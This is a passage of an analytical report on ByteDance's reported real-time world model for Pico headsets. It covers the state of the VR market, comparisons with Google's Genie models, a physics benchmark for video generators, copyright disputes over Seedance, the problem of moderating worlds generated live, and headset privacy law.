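Meta has slowed down but is still in the headset market. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that the company would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs". Quarterly revenue at Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses, fell 6% to $443 million because of lower Quest sales. The division lost $4.13 billion that quarter.

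Meta has announced no new Quest, but it plans to release Meta VR Glasses in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. Like the Space Pro, they connect by cable to a separate computing unit, but they would cost a little over half the Space Pro's regular price, before any difference in taxes. Meta would offer a cheaper lightweight headset that doesn't need a data centre to generate the picture, possibly before ByteDance releases the reported model.

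Apple's position is less certain because the evidence comes from reports about its internal plans. 字母榜 wrote that Apple had reportedly paused a major redesign of the Vision Pro after a routine update. 旧叔笔谈, citing reports by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman and the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo in the first half of 2026, wrote that Apple had shelved further development, stopped work on a lighter and cheaper version, and moved its engineers to AI glasses and its software staff to Siri teams. Either way, Apple is unlikely to release a much lighter Vision Pro soon, but it could resume a paused redesign more easily than it could rebuild a team.

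Apple has never published sales figures for the Vision Pro. One outside estimate, cited by 旧叔笔谈, put total sales at about 600,000 by April 2026. If that is roughly right, Apple sold fewer headsets in over two years than the whole industry shipped in two weak quarters.

### Is their retreat an opening or a warning?

The retreat clearly benefits ByteDance. No new Quest will compete with the Space Pro this winter, and people who want something lighter than a Vision Pro can't get it from Apple. Developers who depend on headset sales have a reason to consider another platform. ByteDance can also wait, since it doesn't need Pico to make a profit next year.

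The fall in shipments may also partly reflect higher prices rather than a loss of interest. IDC noted that Meta raised the prices of the Quest 3 and the cheaper Quest 3S in April because memory chips had become more expensive, and that US inflation had made buyers more cautious about costly devices. Some of these buyers might return if prices fell. The cheap headset Bloomberg described would suit them, but a 15,999-yuan headset is too expensive.

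The case for weak demand is stronger, however. Meta offered low prices and many games, and Apple offered excellent hardware, but neither made headsets a common household device. Reality Labs had lost nearly $88 billion by mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). That sum includes the glasses, but it still suggests that money alone doesn't create demand. Meta also knows better than any outsider how often people use their headsets, so its caution also suggests that demand is weak.

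ByteDance's best hope is that it can supply what Meta and Apple could not, an endless range of worlds made on request. The reported model could change the market if people stopped using their headsets for lack of such content, but better content would help only a little if they stopped because headsets are isolating or tiring to wear. Pico's figures on how many Space Pro owners still wear the headset after three months would be better evidence of the reason than first-week sales.

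### Could ByteDance sell it in the United States?

ByteDance would have to challenge both companies without access to their home market, at least at first. heise wrote in March that Pico had not released any headsets in the United States, probably because of Meta's strong position there and the political dispute over ByteDance's ownership of TikTok. *TikTok’s owner is reportedly building a headset* (Morris, 2025), published in Fortune, also described relations between ByteDance and the Trump administration as uneasy.

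Pico's plans for overseas sales in 2027 don't mention the United States, and relying on cloud generation would make it harder to enter that market later. A headset that does its own computing can be shipped anywhere, but a world generated live needs chips in data centres near its users. ByteDance would have to commit that capacity before it knew whether the US government would let it keep selling the product.

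The European market is open to Pico but shrinking. According to IDC, combined shipments of headsets and display glasses fell 25.2% in Western Europe, about the same as in the United States. They rose 85.8% in China, though display glasses may account for most of that increase.

China is therefore the most promising place to start, and Apple is the more direct rival there. The Vision Pro has a thin selection of local content, in 字母榜's view, and costs 29,999 yuan in China, almost twice the Space Pro's regular price. Pico could take much of Apple's business there and still sell few headsets, since Apple shipped only about 13,000 worldwide in the second quarter.

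## How does it compare with Genie 4 and other world models?

Google's Genie 4 is on sale, while ByteDance's reported model has no public version. The two can't be ranked by quality, because the only figures for ByteDance's model are the frame rate and latency that one unnamed person gave Bloomberg.

### Genie 3, the model ByteDance set out to match

Google DeepMind presented Genie 3 in August 2025 as its first world model that users could steer in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that it generated 720p video at 24 frames per second from a written description. Users could move around and type requests to change the weather or add objects or characters.

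Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, and the model could reproduce how a place had looked up to a minute earlier. In one example, the trees beside a temple looked the same each time they came back into view. The model did this without storing a 3D scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter called the ability "emergent", meaning that it arose from training and nobody built it in separately.

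ByteDance's Seaweed APT2, published two months earlier, had already matched Genie 3's resolution and frame rate, but its memory covered only five seconds.

Public access began in January 2026, when Google opened a prototype called Project Genie to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Google later opened it to Ultra subscribers worldwide and added the ability to base worlds on American places photographed for Street View, according to Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration*. Each world lasted 60 seconds.

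### What Genie 4 added

Google announced Genie 4 on October 28, 2026, though *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the date as October 27. At first only selected testers could use it. Eligible AI Ultra subscribers got access on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026), and developers got it a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Google went from a preview to paying customers in three weeks, while ByteDance had not done so eight weeks after its October demonstration.

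Genie 4 generates sound, including footsteps, crowds and dialogue, together with the picture. Users can also change more while the world is running. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists new characters, events, camera moves and weather among the possible requests.

Genie 4 uses a language model for complicated events. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash splits a request into steps, monitors the video as it appears and keeps the steps on track. If the user asks for a robbery at the bakery, Gemini might plan for a stranger to enter, empty the till and run towards the church. If the user then asks for the door to be locked, Gemini has to revise the plan.

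Google DeepMind divides the work the same way in a robotics experiment. Another Gemini model plans a robot's task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. An interactive drama would need something similar, though Google has not shown that this works for a story that continues over several episodes.

Genie 4's voice control is less advanced than Google's descriptions may suggest. Its characters can talk to the user, but the developer version doesn't accept live audio or video, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026). For voice control, developers would need separate software to turn speech into text. Bloomberg described ByteDance's model as responding to the user's voice or movements, so ByteDance's plan goes further in this respect than what Google sells.

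### How long does a Genie 4 world last?

The published figures range from one minute to two. Google DeepMind gives "around a minute of continuous interaction", while Gangwar reported that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. 凤凰网, citing Google's documentation, reported that sessions last at most 120 seconds and that the picture is most consistent for the first 45 to 90. These figures suggest that a session can last two minutes, but that the world is reliable for only about one.

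The comparison with Genie 3 holds only against Project Genie's original 60-second limit. Google had claimed several minutes for Genie 3 in 2025, and in November 2026 it raised Project Genie's limit to three minutes, so the older model now offers longer sessions than the newer one. The same update lets users link several Genie 3 worlds, which resembles the door to outer space in ByteDance's demonstration, though 凤凰网 didn't explain how the links work.

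Users also can't reopen a Genie 4 world after the session ends, because the model works from a moving window of recent frames and stores no 3D scene.

Google DeepMind acknowledges several other weaknesses, and most of them would affect the uses planned for ByteDance's model:

- Objects and details drift more after several complex requests and when the user moves around, which is what players do all the time.
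- Text is often legible only if it was in the original description. The bakery's sign might be readable, but a letter that a character opens later might not be.
- Interactions between several users and characters are still a research problem, which limits multiplayer games and dramas with a large cast.
- The model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

Popular AI gave the example of a castle that has an extra tower when the user returns. A film-maker exploring a shot could accept that change, but the designer of a persistent game world could not.

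### Response time and price

On a fast network, Genie 4's picture responds 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after a key press, and a change requested in text takes one to two seconds, which gives context for Bloomberg's latency figure. 凤凰网 took the Genie 4 figures from the technology site Unite.AI, which cited Google's developer guide.

At 24 frames per second, 5 to 12 images appear before the user sees the effect of a key press. Bloomberg's figure of 0.05 seconds is probably only the time per image, which for Genie 4 would be about 0.04 seconds. The reported model may therefore respond no faster than Genie 4.

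Distance from the data centre adds to the delay, and controls stutter noticeably when the network's round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds. Google serves Genie 4 only from data centres in the United States, so ByteDance would have an advantage with users in China if it ran the reported model there.

Google charges developers $17.50 per million tokens, the small units in which AI companies measure output. One frame counts as 240 tokens, so the price is:

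240 tokens × 24 frames × $17.50 / 1,000,000 = about $0.10 per second

That is $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour, about five times what Decart charges for the successor to Oasis. As with Decart, the price doesn't show what the computing costs Google.

A live-stream host might accept the price, since an hour would cost less than four cents per viewer with 10,000 people watching the same world. But that hour would take at least 30 two-minute sessions, each with a new world, so the time limit is a bigger obstacle for the host than the price. For private worlds, the price alone rules out most entertainment. Google also limits how many sessions a developer can run at once, and the highest tier that 凤凰网 listed allows ten.

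Genie 4 doesn't suit short dramas for phones either, because it produces only widescreen pictures.

| | Reported model | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 20, from one unnamed person | 24 | 24 |
| Resolution | No figure | 720p | 720p |
| Delay | About 0.05 seconds; steps included unknown | Described as real time | 0.2–0.5 seconds from key press to picture |
| Session length | No figure | Up to 3 minutes in Project Genie | Up to 2 minutes |
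| Memory | No figure | About 1 minute | No separate figure; most consistent for the first 45–90 seconds |
| Input | Voice or movement | Movement controls and text | Keyboard, text and images |
| Headset | Meant to work with Pico | None announced | None announced |
| Public access | None | Project Genie, for subscribers | Project Genie, for subscribers; paid access for developers |

The frame rate Bloomberg reported, if correct, is slightly below Genie 3's. That difference matters less than the missing figures for resolution, session length and memory. At 20 frames per second, the model could be far more or far less useful than Genie 4, depending on whether its memory of the town lasts an hour or five seconds.

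### Other ways to make a world

Other companies use the term "world model" for systems that a frame rate would hardly describe.

World Labs (with Atlas) and Tencent (with Hunyuan world model 2.0) focus on lasting 3D scenes, which suit designers who want to keep working on the same scene over time.

Alibaba's HappyOyster is closer to Genie because it generates scenes the user can steer. It is probably ByteDance's more direct competitor in China, where both companies also sell cloud computing and video generation.

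Nvidia's Cosmos is a family of models for companies that build robots and self-driving cars. A carmaker can use it to turn one recorded or simulated street scene into many training videos with different conditions, such as rain, fog or darkness. Nobody has to watch these videos live, so speed matters less than accuracy.

A language model can also build a world by operating ordinary 3D software. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, can write the commands that place the houses, light the street and make the bakery door open. The result is a normal 3D project, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the games that coding agents build for Pico.

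### How well do video models follow the laws of physics?

A cup that falls from a table 80 centimetres high should reach the floor in about 0.4 seconds, or eight frames at 20 frames per second. A cup in a generated video might take twice as long and still look believable. Many tests would miss the error because they rely on viewers' impressions.

*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, checks such movements against calculated ones. It uses 400 scenes in which simple objects, such as balls and cubes, fall, slide, collide or stay at rest. The researchers simulated 243 of the scenes, filmed 121 in a laboratory and took 36 from physics channels on YouTube.

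For each scene, the model receives the first image, with labels for quantities such as mass and speed, and has to complete five tasks. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores the answers, and where possible software also compares the objects' positions and movements with the correct ones. The researchers tested 11 models and ran every task three times. The table gives scores for three of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

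| Task | Seedance 2.0 | Google's Veo 3.1 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the numbers in the image | 0.597 | 0.408 | 0.921 |
| Pick out the relevant objects | 0.490 | 0.357 | 0.719 |
| Choose the right formula and fill in the numbers | 0.478 | 0.325 | 0.824 |
| Show where the objects will be at a given moment | 0.485 | 0.316 | 0.651 |
| Generate the whole movement | 0.315 | 0.160 | 0.406 |
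| Average | 0.473 | 0.313 | 0.704 |

Seedance 2.0 had the highest average of the five video models. Two image generators did better overall, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, which scored 0.699. But on the last task they produced a few still images of the movement instead of a video, so their scores there are not fully comparable.

The average is a poor measure of how well a model can simulate virtual worlds, because four of the five tasks, such as writing a formula on a white background, don't test realistic movement. The last task is the most relevant, and it was the hardest for Seedance, which scored 0.315. That score combines several measures, including how closely the pixels match and how wrong the speeds are, so it doesn't mean that 31.5% of the movements were correct.

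Seedance did worse on scenes that combined several physical laws, such as a ball that rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. It scored 0.389 on these, against 0.450 to 0.510 on the simpler groups. In one video the researchers describe, the model kept the arrow showing an object's starting velocity but moved the object in the wrong direction. A similar mistake in an interactive world could send a cup to the right when the user pushes it to the left.

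*Apple-π* did not test interactive models, so its results apply only indirectly to Genie or the reported model. A live version of Seedance would have to generate video in far fewer steps, which could make its physics worse. Veo's low score doesn't apply to Genie 4, which builds on a different model, Gemini Omni.

### Can ByteDance catch up?

In the physics test, which neither company designed, Seedance 2.0 beat Veo 3.1 on all five tasks and scored almost twice as high for movement. If the reported model builds on Seedance, it starts from one of the best video generators available. ByteDance also has a huge supply of video from Douyin and TikTok, and APT2 showed that its researchers could make a generator fast enough for live use.

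But a video of someone walking past a bakery doesn't record which key would have produced that walk, or what would have happened if the person had pushed the door. An interactive model has to learn how actions lead to results. In practice, this is the problem behind the investor Guo Tao's objection that ByteDance lacks data on physical interaction.

ByteDance can reduce this shortage. Software can estimate the camera's path from ordinary videos, and a game can record every key press with the resulting picture. ActWorld's training set of 100,000 videos of actions is a start. Google faces the same problem but has worked on it for longer. It introduced two earlier Genie models in 2024, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that DeepMind had been researching simulated environments for more than a decade.

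ByteDance has less experience with whole 3D worlds than World Labs and Tencent, which have made them their main aim. Its published tools are strongest at estimating depth and making single objects. This would be a serious weakness if ByteDance wanted to sell lasting 3D scenes, but it matters less for a model that generates every frame, as Genie does.

Google may have a larger advantage in language models, since Zhang reportedly thinks ByteDance won't catch up in AI until 2029 or later. Genie 4 relies on Gemini to plan events, but it uses a model from the Flash series, which Google designs for speed and low cost. ByteDance may therefore not need to match Google's best language model to do something similar.

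ByteDance can therefore probably match Genie 3's resolution and frame rate. It is much less certain that ByteDance can match Genie 3's one-minute memory, because neither Bloomberg's report nor the October demonstration included evidence that it has closed that gap.

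## What legal and privacy questions does it raise?

If the reported model builds on Seedance, it inherits a copyright dispute that ByteDance has only partly settled. Live generation would also require ByteDance to check each world while someone is already in it. The headset raises privacy questions because its cameras track the wearer's eyes and face and film the room. No regulator or court is known to have applied any law to the reported model, so ByteDance's obligations can only be inferred from general rules on AI, live streaming and personal data.

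### Hollywood's complaints about Seedance 2.0

Seedance 2.0 launched on February 12, 2026. Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, linked the dispute that followed to an AI-generated video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent ByteDance letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyright.

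On February 20, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter. It was the MPA's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA gave ByteDance a week to list the steps it had taken.

ByteDance and the MPA disagreed about who was responsible. ByteDance told the news agency AFP that it would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users", LexisNexis reported. The MPA replied in a letter, quoted by ArcaMax, that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works without consent and released it without guardrails. It would be even harder to blame users for what appears in a live world, because although they might ask for a famous character, ByteDance's computers would generate and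 deliver every frame.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and likenesses, which is a separate legal question from copyright. A studio can own the character Iron Man, while an actor has rights in their own face and voice, so both could bring claims over a single generated scene.

In March, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch wrote to ByteDance's chief executive calling on the company to shut down Seedance 2.0, and dismissed its promises of better safeguards as "a delay tactic" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, 2026). Japan opened an inquiry into videos whose characters resembled ones from anime.

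### What the August agreement settled

ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on August 17. It covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) lists TikTok, its American joint venture, the video editor CapCut and the app Dreamina "among others". Pico isn't on the list. ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, described the agreement as a framework for cooperation across various products and platforms as the technology develops, so it could extend to a headset.

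Neither ByteDance nor the MPA published the safeguards in their agreement. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* notes that the MPA had complained about both the videos Seedance generates and the films ByteDance allegedly used to train it. The agreement mainly addresses the generated videos. It isn't a licence, and it isn't clear that ByteDance has paid the studios for anything the model learned from their films.

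ByteDance's filters seem to have improved. PlayGround.ru, a Russian gaming site, reported on a study in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to generate Hollywood characters and deepfakes of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. This evidence is second-hand and concerns finished clips. If those filters check the prompt and the completed video, ByteDance would need different ones for a world generated in real time, because there is no completed video to check.

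No studio is known to have sued ByteDance over Seedance.

### The YouTubers' lawsuit

In a California lawsuit, Matt Fisher, Golfholics and Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels, accuse ByteDance's American company of copying millions of YouTube videos to train its video generators. They want to represent other creators as well.

ByteDance (2026) asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the case, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused in early October. She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

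The decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that ByteDance did what the plaintiffs allege. It's also unclear whether the case concerns the reported model, because MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) gives MagicVideo, another ByteDance video generator, as the example. The outcome still matters for a world model, which needs a great deal of video. If a court ruled that ByteDance could not take it from YouTube, the company would depend more on licensed material and videos from its own apps.

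### Who has the rights to an immersive film?

ByteDance addressed copyright only briefly at the launch of Seedance Space. 李 reported that the model had "reached a cooperation" with Volcano Ark, the platform ByteDance's cloud business uses to offer AI models to customers, but didn't explain what the cooperation covers.

Volcano Ark belongs to ByteDance, so an arrangement with it can't by itself provide rights that belong to a film studio or an actor. The arrangement could give Seedance Space access to Volcano Ark's copyright filters or to material that Volcano Ark has licensed from others. PICO Story's option to appear beside the stars of a classic film would need permission from the film's owner and possibly from the actors.

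Filters are less effective at protecting people who aren't famous. A user could give Seedance 2.5 photographs of a neighbour and a recording of their voice as reference material. A filter may recognise Tom Cruise, but it is unlikely to recognise the neighbour. China's Civil Code generally requires a person's consent to use their portrait, forbids using information technology to fake it in a way that infringes their rights, and gives voices similar protection. The service would need some way to confirm that consent.

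### Checking a world while it is being made

Before anyone publishes a clip, software can check all of it and a person can review doubtful cases. A 30-second clip at 24 frames per second has 720 frames, so a program that needs 10 milliseconds per frame would check it in 7.2 seconds. That adds little to a wait of several minutes, and ByteDance has to check each clip only once, however many people watch it.

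In a live world, the model generates the next frame only after the user acts. The service can check the request first, but a user can avoid a character's name by asking for a man in red armour and then for a glowing circle on his chest. The model may also produce something forbidden that nobody requested. The service therefore has to check the pictures and sound as well.

With the same assumed program and a price of $2 per chip-hour, the choices at 20 frames per second look like this:

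| Method | Added delay | Added cost per user-hour | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every frame before showing it | At least 10 ms | $0.40 | The program may miss something that only a sequence of frames reveals |
| Show every frame while checking it | None | $0.40 | The user may briefly see a forbidden image |
| Check one frame per second after showing it | None | $0.02 | A forbidden image may stay visible for about a second, or escape the check |

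These figures are illustrative. A program that understands speech, gestures and what happened in the preceding minute would need more computing power. Human moderators could watch some shared streams but could hardly watch thousands of private worlds.

Hiding a forbidden image also doesn't remove it from the model's memory. If a forbidden character has entered the bakery, the next block will probably contain it too. The service would have to return to an earlier point or restart the world.

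A service can delay a live stream by five seconds, which gives software or a moderator more time to stop the broadcast. That delay wouldn't work for a person alone in a headset, because the world would no longer respond to them in real time.

ByteDance has not described such a system. In its introduction, *Seedance 2.0* mentions a structured safety assessment throughout the model's development, but doesn't explain how the assessment works.

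### What Chinese rules require

Several Chinese regulations cover parts of the plan:

| Regulation | In force since | Requirement relevant to generated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on live-streaming services (互联网直播服务管理规定) | December 2016 | Platforms must be able to cut off a stream immediately and must keep content and logs for 60 days |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定) | January 2023 | Providers must label realistic immersive scenes that could mislead the public; services that edit faces or voices must tell users to get the person's separate consent |
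| Measures for labelling AI-generated content (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法) | September 2025 | Virtual scenes need a clear label in the opening picture; generated files need a hidden label in their metadata |
| Measures on live-stream shopping (直播电商监督管理办法) | February 2026 | Sellers who use AI-generated people must keep telling viewers that these people are generated |

The labelling measures allow further labels during a virtual scene but don't require them, so someone walking through the old town alone might see only one notice, at the start. If a host broadcast the same walk, the rules for video would probably apply as well. These require a label near the player in addition to one in the opening picture, so viewers who joined late would still see the label near the player.

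The hidden label is less straightforward because it belongs in a file's metadata, the information stored with the file, and a live world doesn't have to produce a file. If a user saves a recording, the service would have to label that file.

A film-maker may not want a visible label across a shot. The measures let a provider supply unlabelled material if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

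In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China also published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. These services would have to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft could cover a drama character who remembers a viewer and offers comfort, but it would not cover a scene of an empty street. The final rules may differ in detail.

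### What does the headset know about its wearer?

According to IT168, Pico's Luna chip uses data from the Space Pro's 12 cameras and depth sensor to track the wearer's eyes and hands, measure distances and map the room. 凤凰网科技 also lists face tracking. Luna is in the computing unit the wearer carries, so the headset can do this without sending camera images to a data centre.

A generated world would need only some of the data:

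| Data | Would a cloud service need it? |
|---|---|
| Head position | Yes, continuously, to generate the right view |
| Hand movements | Yes, for actions, but a position or a command such as "push" could replace the pictures |
| Voice | Yes, for voice control, as sound or as words transcribed in the headset |
| Gaze direction | Only if the model generates more detail where the wearer is looking |
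| Facial expressions | Only if a character responds to them or other people see them on the wearer's digital double |
| Pictures or a map of the room | Only if the world includes the real room |

A fully invented town is better for privacy than a generated character who sits on the wearer's sofa. The service needs the sofa's location to put the character in the right place, and it may need a picture to match the lighting.

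Even without pictures of the eyes, gaze data could show that the wearer looked at a cake for three seconds and ignored the bread, which would interest an advertiser. In a paper on its older Quest Pro headset, Meta describes giving apps "abstracted gaze data" instead of pictures of the eyes, for example so that a digital double can make eye contact. The app can still track where the person is looking.

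Measurements of the eyes can also help identify people. TechNode's *Pico 4 Pro headset launched with eye and face tracking functions* (2023) reported that an earlier Pico headset told family members apart by the distance between their pupils. Many strangers share the same pupil distance, so this measurement may distinguish people within a household but not identify someone in a crowd.

The cameras show Doubao what the wearer sees, so they may also capture a visitor who hasn't agreed to be filmed. An app like the one 差评 tried could then bring up stored information about that visitor.

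### What has Pico promised?

PICO Business says in a leaflet for an older headset, the PICO 4 Enterprise, that the device discards pictures of the eyes, hands, face and surroundings immediately after processing them, and doesn't upload them. According to the leaflet, Pico stores device-management data, such as serial numbers and network information, in Singapore and the United States and doesn't share it with other ByteDance companies.

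The leaflet is not a privacy policy, and its promises don't cover the Space Pro. Even if they did, they would leave a gap for cloud-generated worlds, because a headset could delete every picture of the wearer's eyes and still upload the gaze direction calculated from those pictures. Keeping data away from other ByteDance companies would also be difficult, because the reported plan relies on the group's cloud business to generate the worlds.

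In China, where the Space Pro is already on sale, the Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive. A company that relies on consent must obtain it separately for such data, and may process the data only when necessary for a specific purpose. Using the data to sharpen the picture where the wearer looks is one such purpose. Using it to choose advertisements would be a separate purpose and would need its own justification.

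### What would change abroad?

字母榜 named room scanning, eye tracking and live recognition of the surroundings as the main privacy issues if Pico expands abroad. Pico's management told journalists it would adapt its approach to local law, which leaves open whether buyers everywhere would get the same protection.

If Pico sold the headset in the United States, state laws could matter as much as federal ones. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting iris scans, face geometry or voiceprints, and lets people sue over violations. Pico would need that consent if the headset recognised its owner by their iris, but might not need it if the headset only calculated where someone was looking.

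Europe is a more likely market. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any data that relates to an identifiable person, including a record of head movements linked to an account. It sets stricter conditions for biometric data used to identify someone. The EU's AI Act, which is being phased in, also requires companies to mark generated video in a machine-readable form and to tell people when a system is being used to recognise their emotions. The emotion recognition requirement could apply if a drama character reacted to the wearer's expression.

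The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China, including by giving staff there remote access. TikTok has challenged the decision in court. ByteDance would need data centres in or near Europe anyway to keep the delay short, but local servers would not solve the legal problem if engineers in China could open the data.
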